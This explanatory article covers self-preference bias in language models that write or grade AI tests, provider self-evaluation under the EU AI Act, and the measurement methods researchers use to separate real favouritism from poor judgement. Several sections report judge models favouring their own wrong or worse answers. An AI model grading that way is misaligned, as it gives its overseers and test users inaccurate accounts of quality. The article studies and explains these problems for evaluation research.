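# Self-preference in AI-written and AI-graded tests, and reliance on provider-built evaluations

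## How tests for AI systems are written, graded and used as proof of compliance

A test of an AI system is a set of questions or tasks and a method for scoring the system's performance. A test that many people reuse is called a benchmark. Companies publish test scores when they release a system, customers use the scores to choose between products, and in the European Union a company's own test results can form part of the legal case for selling a product. Until a few years ago, people wrote and graded nearly all tests. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of that work. The model that writes or grades a test is sometimes the same one that takes it, or a related model from the same company.

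Who writes and grades an AI test matters for two reasons that are easily confused. A language model may favour text like its own, even if nobody intends it to. The company behind the model also usually profits from a good score, regardless of who grades the test.

### One question from start to finish

MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, contains a question about what happens when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds in the secondary market. The options are that the money supply increases, that it decreases, that it stays the same and that the discount rate changes. A test item is a question like this, together with any other material the model receives with it. Someone had to write the item, and someone had to decide that the first option is correct and enter it in the answer key, the set of answers that count as correct in scoring (researchers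 often call them labels). The model then picks an option, and a person or a simple program compares it with the key.

People also make mistakes in these steps. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes three kinds of faulty item: questions that can be read in several ways although the key accepts only one, wrong keys, and grading programs that reject a right answer because of its format. For instance, a program that expects the letter A may fail a model that writes out the whole option. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports two wrong keys in a 28-question high-school statistics exam, found by rechecking every multiple-choice item for which at most one model's answer matched the key. This method misses a wrong key when the models make the same mistake.

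A language model can do any of these steps. A generator model writes test items and sometimes the answer key as well. A judge model scores or compares answers. Judge models became common after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made a systematic case for them in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The researchers asked two small models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, the bond question, then asked for three examples of how the purchase affects daily life. No answer key can list every acceptable reply to that second request, so they showed both models' replies to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and had it choose between them.

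GPT-4 reasonably preferred Vicuna's reply to LLaMA's, which only repeated phrases about the money supply. But GPT-4 also described Vicuna's reply as relevant and accurate, even though in its first example mortgage and car-loan rates go up when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. Such purchases normally push rates down.

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, which makes Claude, had language models write 154 sets of test questions for *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, and crowdworkers checked their quality. With Bloom, a later Anthropic tool, a researcher describes a behaviour to look for, and models write the scenarios, play the user and score the resulting conversations. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.1 at every stage to compare 16 models, including several Claude models.

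### Why developers hand the work to models

The most obvious reason to use AI to write and grade tests is cost. For OpenAI's GDPval test, people in 44 occupations wrote tasks from their own jobs. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) put the cost of those tasks at more than $500,000 and the cost of their own model-written questions at less than $1,000, though they concede that GDPval's data are better. Human grading is also expensive. Annotators and reviewers spent more than 500 hours on *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test that required step-by-step checks of solutions to difficult mathematics problems.

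The low price of generating test questions leaves out the cost of checking them. For *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of whether chatbots with a memory make too much of personal details, DeepSeek-v3.2 wrote 180 questions for about four cents, but human checkers had to read all 180 and accepted 19.7% of them. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) write in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* that tests experts help design are slow and expensive to produce, while generated ones often contain unrealistic, redundant or irrelevant examples. The problem is worst for small languages, where few people can do the checking. An error analysis of Icelandic tests in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) showed clear differences between material that people wrote or translated and material that machines produced, especially where nobody had corrected the machine's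 output.

Tests can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so close together, near the highest level yet reached, that the scores no longer distinguish them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, and in 42.9% of those less than two years old. A developer that needs new tests this often has little patience for a long project with a panel of experts. Anthropic gives much the same reason for building Bloom, which its staff used to design and generate four sets of tests in a few days. But tests produced quickly without experts may saturate sooner, since benchmarks from expert curators in the study's sample were less saturated than others of comparable age.

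Some questions have become too hard for the people developers can hire. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which PhD-level specialists checked claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects. Hidden among these were claims whose correct verdicts the researchers already knew, and the specialists judged 60.8% of them correctly. Accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds in which models proposed verdicts with evidence and the specialists decided whether to accept them. The models grew stronger from round to round, so part of the gain comes from better proposals. Still, the result favours having a model draft the answer key and a person rule on it, which is a good deal safer than using the model's key without review. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that human ability itself limits the tests people can write.

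### Matching, comparing and scoring

Matching answers against a key is the cheapest way to grade. A program can do it, and anyone who runs the program gets the same score, because people make nearly all the judgements when they write the key. This method suits questions with short, definite answers.

For open questions, a judge model can compare two answers and name the better one or declare a tie. Comparison reveals small differences, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, from 45 pairs for ten models to 190 for twenty. The verdict can also depend on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. They addressed this by asking twice and counting a win only if the same answer won in both orders.

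Newer judges differ widely in how much an answer's position affects their choice. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 of them in *Reliability without Validity* and found almost no preference for either position in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model, the preference moved one position's share of wins about 19 percentage points away from 50%. A preference for longer answers, which Zheng and colleagues had also flagged, was very small in all 21.

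A judge model can also score one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10. This is easier to scale up, but the scores tend to shift when someone replaces the judge. A checklist narrows the task to deciding whether an answer meets each criterion. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which examines the medical summaries that Google's search engine generates, used GPT-4.1 to make this decision for 41,180 criteria from physicians' checklists.

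AI judges are better at both comparing and scoring answers when they see a correct solution. On ten maths questions, with the answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution and in 3 of 20 with one. Agreement among several judges is a poor substitute for a reference solution. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports tests in which five models marked physics questions without a reference solution. On 13 questions, all five gave full marks where the human marker had given zero.

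How well do judge models match people overall? Zheng and colleagues reported agreement above 80% for GPT-4, about the level at which people agreed with each other, and that figure did much to make the method respectable. It is less impressive than it looks, because two graders who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' question set, Norman and colleagues found that a judge with 85% raw agreement has a kappa of only about 0.48. The 85% figure also excludes comparisons that people called a tie.

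### How a result can mislead in the provider's favour

When a company reports that its model did well on a test, the result may make the company look better than it should because the model favors itself, because the company has an interest in the outcome, or because someone chose to test something convenient. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the other two.

Zheng and colleagues gave a model's preference for its own answers its first common name, "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so with limited data Zheng and colleagues drew no conclusion about whether the models had this bias. A proper experiment was difficult because nobody could easily rewrite an answer in another model's style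 without also changing its quality.

Many later researchers use the term self-preference for a judge model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models or people. Some of this preference may be justified, since a strong model often does give the better answer. Harmful self-preference occurs when a judge favours a worse output of its own over a better one from another source.

A test can become biased before it is graded. The model that generates it may write questions that happen to suit it, or put its own mistakes into the answer key and later earn marks for repeating them. A test's self-bias is how much better a model does on a test it wrote or graded than it should by some independent measure. Yuan and colleagues use human-made tests as that measure. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, use the average ranking that other models produce,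 which is weaker evidence because those models may have biases of their own. However, *OP-Bench* reports no systematic advantage for models similar to its generator.

A company that runs its own tests can favour itself without influencing the grading, by repeating a disappointing test, leaving it out or describing the result kindly. Developers usually publish their results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and findings. These reports do include unfavourable results. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on its own automated audit, meaning roughly that it best behaves as its makers intend, but reported a slight regression in misaligned behaviour for Claude Mythos 5.1. The Mythos card also shows how much discretion a developer has in interpreting results. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of the model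 trained only to be helpful scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. That may well be right, but Anthropic had an interest in the outcome.

Outsiders also cannot see what a developer leaves out. Akhtar and colleagues, who reviewed 61 reports from major developers, caution that the available results for leading models may be incomplete or selective. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes 45 questions that anyone who uses a judge model should answer in writing, including who funds the evaluation, what the grading criteria miss and whose values they embed.

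The choice of what to test can mislead even when the grading is flawless and nobody hides anything. Norman and colleagues ranked Llama 3.3 70B fifth among their 21 judge models on one benchmark and twentieth on another. A company free to choose the benchmark could choose one on which its model ranks higher. Wan and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that 39.7% of benchmarking effort across the field goes into topics such as maths and coding, although the related occupations account for 3.5% of US jobs.

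Experiments mostly measure the model's bias, because a researcher can swap one judge or generator for another and keep the rest of the test fixed. A company's interests and its choice of tests are much harder to study experimentally. Laws and institutions mostly address these through rules about who checks, who pays and what a company must publish.

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Article 3* text defines a provider as a company, person or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system, one in a category to which the act attaches special duties, meets the legal requirements. Internal control is conformity assessment that the provider carries out alone. Under *Annex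 VI*, the provider checks its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation and verifies that its design process matches that documentation. A notified body is an outside organisation officially designated to carry out conformity assessments. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026 but did not change the definitions of provider, conformity assessment or notified body.

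Outside checks can also come from an external evaluator, a person or organisation outside the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's own tests. An external evaluator need not be a notified body, and organisations that are not notified bodies do much of the outside testing of the most capable models.

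## The summary experiment: models that recognise and prefer their own text

Zheng and colleagues left open whether judge models favour their own answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposed that a judge model favours its own text because it recognises it. The three models tested are long out of date and later work has weakened some of the results, but research on self-preference still tends to start from this experiment.

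### Picking out and preferring their own summaries

The researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which come with human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 then summarised every article. The researchers changed the punctuation and capitals in the models' summaries to match the human ones, so that a model could not recognise its own work by formatting such as bullet points.

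Each model then saw an article with two summaries, its own and one by another model or a person. To measure self-recognition, the researchers asked the model which summary it had written. To measure self-preference, they asked in a separate prompt which was better. Each score is the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders. The averaging mattered because swapping the order reversed Llama 2's preference 89% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and GPT-4's 25%. "Recognition" here only means choosing the right summary more often than chance. The researchers do not claim that a model has any concept of itself.

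GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The other two models also scored above 50% overall, but Llama 2 could tell its summaries only from human ones, not from those of either GPT model. When the researchers showed each model one summary at a time and asked whether it had written it, recognition fell for all three, and GPT-4 usually answered no even for its own summaries.

All three models preferred their own summaries, most strongly over human-written ones. When two models judged the same pairs, their self-preference scores added up to more than 1, so on at least some articles each model preferred its own summary to the other's, and they cannot both have been right.

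### Training models to recognise themselves

A correlation across three models would mean little, so the researchers changed the models' ability to recognise their own text. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on a small set of examples to answer the authorship question correctly. After 500 examples, both scored above 90%. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition, and training on one news collection carried over to the other.

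The researchers then tried to rule out other explanations. One was that training had improved the summaries, which might give a model good reason to prefer them, but judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training. The researchers also trained models on unrelated questions, such as which summary was longer or had more vowels, and these models fell on the same line. Finally, they told the models who had written each summary, sometimes falsely. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled with their own name. On CNN/DailyMail, and for Llama 2, the labels made no clear difference.

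This is good evidence that recognition and preference are correlated, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. The recognition and quality questions both show two summaries and ask for a "1" or a "2". Training rewarded the model for giving the number of its own summary, and that habit could carry over to the quality question. Training also made the models more confident in general, which pushes both scores away from 50%. The control tasks do not settle the question of cause, because none of them rewarded a model for choosing its own work.

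Panickssery and colleagues call their evidence initial and say proof would need tools for looking inside models. They also had no human ratings to show how often the preferred summary was actually better. As a cleaner test, they suggest rewording a model's text until the model no longer recognises it, then checking whether the preference falls.

A later rerun of the summary experiment casts doubt on the original result. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked only at articles where the judge's own summary was the worse of the two. GPT-4 gave its own summary roughly even odds, but gave similarly poor summaries from other models odds about 18 percentage points higher on CNN/DailyMail and 23 points higher on XSUM. It was lenient with weak summaries, but no more lenient with its own than with those of other models. The rerun relied on GPT-5,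 another OpenAI model, to decide which summaries were worse, and it covered only 59 such CNN/DailyMail articles and 104 such XSUM articles for GPT-4.

### The rival explanation: predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that authorship hardly matters. On their account, judges favour text that is predictable to them, and a model's own text usually is.

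The standard measure of this is perplexity. A language model assigns each word a probability given the words before it (strictly, each token, which may be only part of a word). For a text of N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives the three words of the headline "Floods close schools" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Replacing "schools" with "academies", at a probability of 1/64, raises the perplexity to 8, although the meaning barely changes. Models write by picking words to which they give a high probability, so their own text tends to have low perplexity for them, as does anyone else's text in a similar style.

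Wataoka and colleagues first measured how much eight judges favoured themselves. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote. Their measure compares how often the judge agrees with people in two situations:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people prefer it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people prefer that one)

People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them, or 94.5%. They preferred the other model's answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in only 118, or 42.5%. The difference, 0.52, was the largest of the eight. In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it could not see the objects around the user, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. The 0.52 probably overstates the bias,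 because people preferred GPT-4 in 88% of these pairs, so even an unrelated judge that favoured the usually stronger model would score above zero.

To test their explanation, the researchers sorted pairs of answers by how much more predictable one was than the other. Five of the six judges they could test favoured the more predictable answer, and four did so more strongly than people did. For four of the six, the pattern was similar whether or not the judge had written one of the answers.

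The researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they never tested the explanation on the judge with the largest bias. The explanation fits another judge, oasst-pythia-12b, badly. It favoured predictable text more than people did, and its own text was more predictable to it than other models' text, yet it slightly undervalued its own answers.

### What a rewrite should do

The remedy for the bias depends on which account is correct. A tester can keep the same judge and disguise who wrote each text if recognition is the cause, but removing the names does nothing if the cause is predictability. In that case, a model closely related to the tested model may be almost as biased as the tested model itself.

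An ordinary rewrite of the judge's answer by another model can't show which account is right, because it makes the answer both harder to recognise and harder to predict. The accounts predict different results only when one of these changes without the other.

| Change to the judge's own answer | If recognition drives the preference | If predictability drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites it in wording the judge neither recognises nor expects | Preference falls | Preference falls |
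| Another model rewrites it in wording the judge does not recognise but finds just as predictable | Preference falls | Preference stays |
| Another model rewrites it in unexpected wording, but the judge still recognises the content | Preference stays | Preference falls |
| The wording stays the same, but a label credits it to another model | Preference falls | Preference stays |

### Disguised answers

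Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, ran the kind of test that the 2024 researchers had suggested. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, gave a short reason for each answer, and then judged their own answers against those of the other models. In the key cases, where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, judges were more likely to choose an answer if they also identified it as their own, with a correlation of 0.63.

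A separate model then replaced two words in each judge's answer with synonyms. The judges recognised their own answers less often and chose the correct rival answer more often. Four additional judges became 3 to 7 percentage points more accurate on these cases. Human annotators who compared 500 answers before and after the change saw no difference in quality, so worse writing does not explain the result.

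However, the synonym test cannot separate the two accounts. Mahbub and Feng took the idea from detectors of AI-written text, which rely on small edits raising a model's perplexity more in its own text than in other text. The edits therefore probably made the answers less predictable as well as less recognisable. Some individual results also fit the recognition account poorly. Mistral-Small-24B gained the most accuracy of the four additional judges, but it had identified its own answers only 8% of the time before the edits and 7% after. When another model restyled Llama-3.3-70B's faulty code, Llama's accuracy in judging it against GPT-3.5's correct code rose from 23% to 55%, while its recognition stayed at about 14%. That comparison seems to rest on only 22 problems, judging by the percentages.

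The researchers next had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers sounded like the judge. Under either account, this should have weakened the preference, but recognition and harmful self-preference both rose. Mahbub and Feng conclude that when the style is the same, the judge prefers the answer it agrees with. Rewording cannot fix this, because it leaves any mistakes in the answer unchanged.

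Other results also suggest that disguising the text reduces self-preference but doesn't eliminate it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which rewriting both answers in one style removed a third to a half of the measured self-preference. The raw figures may also overstate it. Roytburg and colleagues reran the reading test with three judges and compared each judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for other models' wrong answers. Two judges showed no extra preference for their own, and the third, Llama-4-Scout, showed one of 6.5 points.

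### Labels, families and measured predictability

Labels can change who a judge thinks wrote a text without changing the text itself. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The models then rated one another's selections on a seven-point scale. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, against 10% by chance, but the models had written none of the sentences.

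Without labels, the judges showed no overall preference for their own selections after the researchers adjusted for quality and strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them. The effect was smaller for research proposals, where the "own" label lowered feasibility scores.

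Chae and colleagues treat both results as evidence against the predictability explanation. The unlabelled result is weak evidence, because every judge read the same stock of sentences and none had its own wording to favour. The label result is stronger, because predictability cannot explain different scores for the same selection. But it shows how judges behave when told who the author is, which testers can easily withhold.

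*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured predictability and found more support for it as an explanation. The study covered four families of related models and never let a judge rate its own text. Judges still gave their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to that judge, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for other text. Controlling for predictability shrank the family effect by 61%. The researchers warn against reading the 61% as the share that predictability causes, because some other quality could make a text both more predictable and better. They did not vary predictability while holding quality fixed, and they name that as the experiment still to do.

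Predictability also leaves much of judges' preference unexplained. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examines judges comparing answers in different languages and finds correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, so perplexity accounts for roughly a tenth to a sixth of the variation. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, again found a link between self-preference and a judge's ability to identify its own output. But that ability is unreliable, and two studies in Żatuchin's review found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

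Apparent self-preference may partly be a preference that models share. Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between human and AI-written descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models' extra preference for their own text averaged 1.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the experiment would very probably have detected an effect of 5 points. This fits the predictability account better, although the analysis did not measure perplexity. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business.

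### Twelve models rating image captions

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) looked for self-preference in models that accept images. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 pictures, giving 54,000 captions. Every model then scored every caption twice, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, giving 1,296,000 scores.

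Their method, Philautia-Eval, starts from a table of the average score each judge gave each caption writer. The researchers first rescale each judge's scores so that strict and lenient judges are comparable, then rescale the scores each writer received from the twelve judges. The result is how far, in standard deviations, a model's rating of its own captions stands out from the other models' ratings of them. Good captions alone cannot produce a high result, because every judge sees the same ones.

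All twelve models favoured their own captions, with and without the references. With references, InternVL2.5-8B had the highest figure, 3.02, while GPT-4o had 0.55 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 0.49. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook some wood for beehives, described a beekeeper who was not in the picture, and gave its caption full marks. Most of the other judges scored that caption below their usual level.

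The figures measure how unusual a model's rating of its own text is, but they don't show much about how many points it gains. Even a small difference looks large when the other judges agree closely, and a real difference can look small when one judge is an outlier. For example, LLaVA-1.5 scored Qwen's captions so low that it widened the spread of scores. Without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen's figure rises from 0.49 to 0.93.

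GPT-4o's self-preference was lower with human reference captions than without them (0.55 against 1.08), but Gemini's was higher (2.64 against 1.84).

Some of the models also favoured related models. LLaVA-1.5 gave relatively high scores to two successors that reuse parts of its training pipeline, and models built on Qwen tended to favour one another. Koyama and colleagues suspect that predictable text is the reason, but they did not test this. Whatever the cause, a tester who uses a related model as judge in place of the original may keep much of the bias.

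The researchers had more success with a weighted combination of five judges, which they fitted to human ratings. InternVL2.5-8B's captions scored 0.34 with this panel and 3.03 when the model judged them itself without references. The panel matched one set of human ratings slightly better than GPT-4o did and another slightly worse, but it requires running five models for every caption.

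## Testing the claim again with answer quality controlled

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. If a strong model writes the better answer in nine pairs out of ten, any accurate judge, including the model itself, will pick its answer nine times out of ten. How often a judge picks its own answers is therefore weak evidence of bias unless we know, independently of that judge, which answers were better.

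| The judge's own answer | Judge picks its own | Judge declares a tie | Judge picks the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is better | Correct (legitimate self-preference) | Error against itself | Error against itself |
| Is equally good | Bias, if it happens more often than picking the other | Correct | No self-preference |
| Is worse | Counts as bias (harmful self-preference) | Milder error in its own favour | Correct |

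A single vote between equally good answers doesn't show self-preference, because the judge had to pick one. Votes for the judge's own answer when it is the worse one are clearer evidence, and most researchers who control for quality count those. But a judge can also pick its own worse answer because it can't tell which is better, and it would then make the same mistake about anyone's answer.

### Questions with checkable answers

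In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) avoided arguments about quality by using tasks with checkable answers. These were 500 maths problems, 1,000 MMLU questions and a set of programming tasks checked by running the code. Eleven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families judged their own answers against those of seven other models, from the very small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. They judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as a tie.

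They then looked at the questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct, and calculated two figures:

legitimate share = (votes for own correct answer) / (all votes for own answer)

harmful rate = (votes for own wrong answer) / (all cases where own answer was wrong)

A judge can usually pick its own answer when it is wrong and the other model's is right, even if most of its votes for itself are legitimate. On the maths problems, about 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were legitimate, yet it picked its own answer 86% of the time when that answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Both figures can be high because Qwen2.5-72B was seldom wrong on a problem that the other model had solved.

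Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tests. These stronger models chose their own answers more often, and more of those choices were justified. On maths, 52% of such choices were justified for Llama-3.2-3B and 97% for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. So the objection is largely right about strong models, because most of their preference for their own answers is justified.

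The harmful rate also tended to rise with ability, though less evenly. On MMLU it was 30% for Llama-3.2-3B and 73% for Llama-3.3-70B, but the same two models had rates of 33% and 34% on maths, and both had 44% on code. Much of the rise on maths comes from the Qwen models. The 86% for Qwen2.5-72B is based on little data, since Roytburg and colleagues counted only 20 such cases when they reran the test. That figure averages the results against seven opponents, weighted equally. Qwen2.5-72B always chose its own wrong answer against five of them, but only about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small.

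A high harmful rate adds few undeserved wins if the judge rarely gives the worse answer. Suppose a strong judge gives a worse answer than its rival on 2 questions in 100 and votes for itself on 86% of them. It gains fewer than 2 undeserved wins. A weak judge that gives a worse answer on 40 in 100 and votes for itself on half of them gains 20.

Chen, Wei and colleagues also had five of the judges reason in writing before giving a verdict, and the harmful rate fell for all five on all three tests. For Qwen2.5-32B it fell from 71% to 56% on maths, from 76% to 57% on MMLU and from 50% to 30% on code. Related models trained to reason at length had even lower rates on maths and code, at 35% and 5%, but only a slightly lower rate on MMLU, at 56%. These models are harder to compare with Qwen2.5-32B because they judged their own answers, which contained different mistakes.

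### A panel of models as the yardstick

For requests with no single correct answer, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used what they call gold judgments: the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which was among the main judges under study. The judges compared answers to 500 general requests, 500 German-to-English translations and 500 questions that invite false answers. The measure of bias is a simple difference:

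bias = (judge's win rate for its own answers) − (panel's win rate for the same answers)

Comparison with the panel's scores can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. These two figures alone suggest that Qwen favoured itself. But the panel gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen had slightly undervalued them.

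Chen, Wang and colleagues justify the subtraction with a standard model of choice:

P(judge picks its own answer) = σ(δ + b)

Here δ is how much better the judge's own answer is than its opponent's, b is the extra credit the judge gives that answer for being its own, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 50%. An unbiased judge has b = 0, so subtracting an unbiased judge's win rate from the actual judge's leaves the effect of b. The same b has more effect when the answers are close in quality. A b of 0.5 raises a 50% chance of winning to 62%, but a 95% chance only to 97%. A judge may therefore look almost unbiased because its opponent is much weaker.

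On this measure, larger models showed less bias, which seems to contradict the harmful rates that Chen, Wei and colleagues found. Llama-3.1-8B favoured itself by 21.6 points and Llama-3.1-70B by 0.4. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), favoured itself by 41.7 points, and one with 14 billion did so by 2.1.

The two results fit together once the bias is split into its parts, as Roytburg and colleagues do:

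bias = (share of own answers that are worse) × (rate of picking them anyway) − (share that are better) × (rate of failing to pick them)

Suppose a large model's answer is better in 90 pairs out of 100. The model picks its own answer in 8 of the 10 pairs where that answer is worse and rejects it in 4 of the 90 where it is better, so its measured bias is 8 − 4 = 4 points. A tiny model's answer is better in only 8 pairs, and the model guesses every time. It picks its own answer in 46 of the 92 pairs where that answer is worse and rejects it in 4 of the 8 where it is better, so its measured bias is 46 − 4 = 42 points. The tiny model has no preference for its own answers, yet it appears far more biased than the large one, which picked its own answer in 80% of the pairs where that answer was worse.

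This is probably what happened with the smallest Qwen model. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiment, the model gave its own worse answers an average probability of 49.8%, about what random guessing would give. Using larger models as judges is still sound advice, because they make fewer such mistakes. But the falling figures do not show that larger models are less influenced by whose answer they are judging.

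The panel is also an imperfect measure of quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues had people judge 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, and the panel agreed with them on 74 (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.43). The panel gave the larger model 66 wins, and people gave it 63. That three-point gap is bigger than several of the biases the panel is meant to detect, including the 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

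Nor do three judges amount to three independent opinions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With the same correlation, a panel of three judges provides about as much information as two independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis ignored errors the judges shared.

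Even so, the panel is useful for measuring large changes. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same style, Llama-3.1-8B's bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. DeepSeek-V3 was not on the panel for this test, so it did not judge its own rewriting.

### Another model's mistake in place of the judge's own

Roytburg and colleagues argue that all these measures leave out a comparison with how often a model votes for wrong answers it did not write. A model that could not solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a correct solution. It would then vote for wrong answers fairly often, whether or not it wrote them.

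Their baseline, the one behind their reruns of the summary and reading tests, separates poor judgement from favouritism in five steps:

1. Take a question on which the judge gave a wrong or worse answer and a comparison model gave a better one.
2. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own.
3. Find another model that also gave a wrong or worse answer to the same question, and put its answer in place of the judge's.
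4. Record the probability that the judge votes for this substitute. If several models qualify, average over them.
5. Subtract the probability for the substitute from the probability for the judge's own answer, average the differences over all such questions, and test whether the result is above zero.

The researchers applied this to 37,448 queries from four earlier sets of experiments, including both studies above. The results vary greatly between judges, as these examples show.

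| Judge and test | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for another model's wrong answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B, maths | 42.7% | 41.3% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |

Gemma is an example of the problem Roytburg and colleagues described. It voted for its own wrong solutions 42.7% of the time, but it voted for other models' wrong solutions at about the same rate, so the 42.7% figure alone is not good evidence of serious self-preference.

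On average, the baseline removed 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured. Roytburg and colleagues treat this share as measurement error. About half (51%) of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, and 44% of the experiments showed either no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers.

The 89.6% is a share of the measured preference, so it does not mean that nine findings in ten were false. In a plain-language summary, Roytburg and colleagues write that the sign of real self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances, which is hard to reconcile with half the findings surviving. Averages can also hide large differences between judges. On maths, the average reduction was 98.8%, but Qwen2.5-72B kept 20 of its 54 points of measured preference. Seven of the eleven judges raised the average with reductions above 100%, because they favoured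 other models' mistakes over their own.

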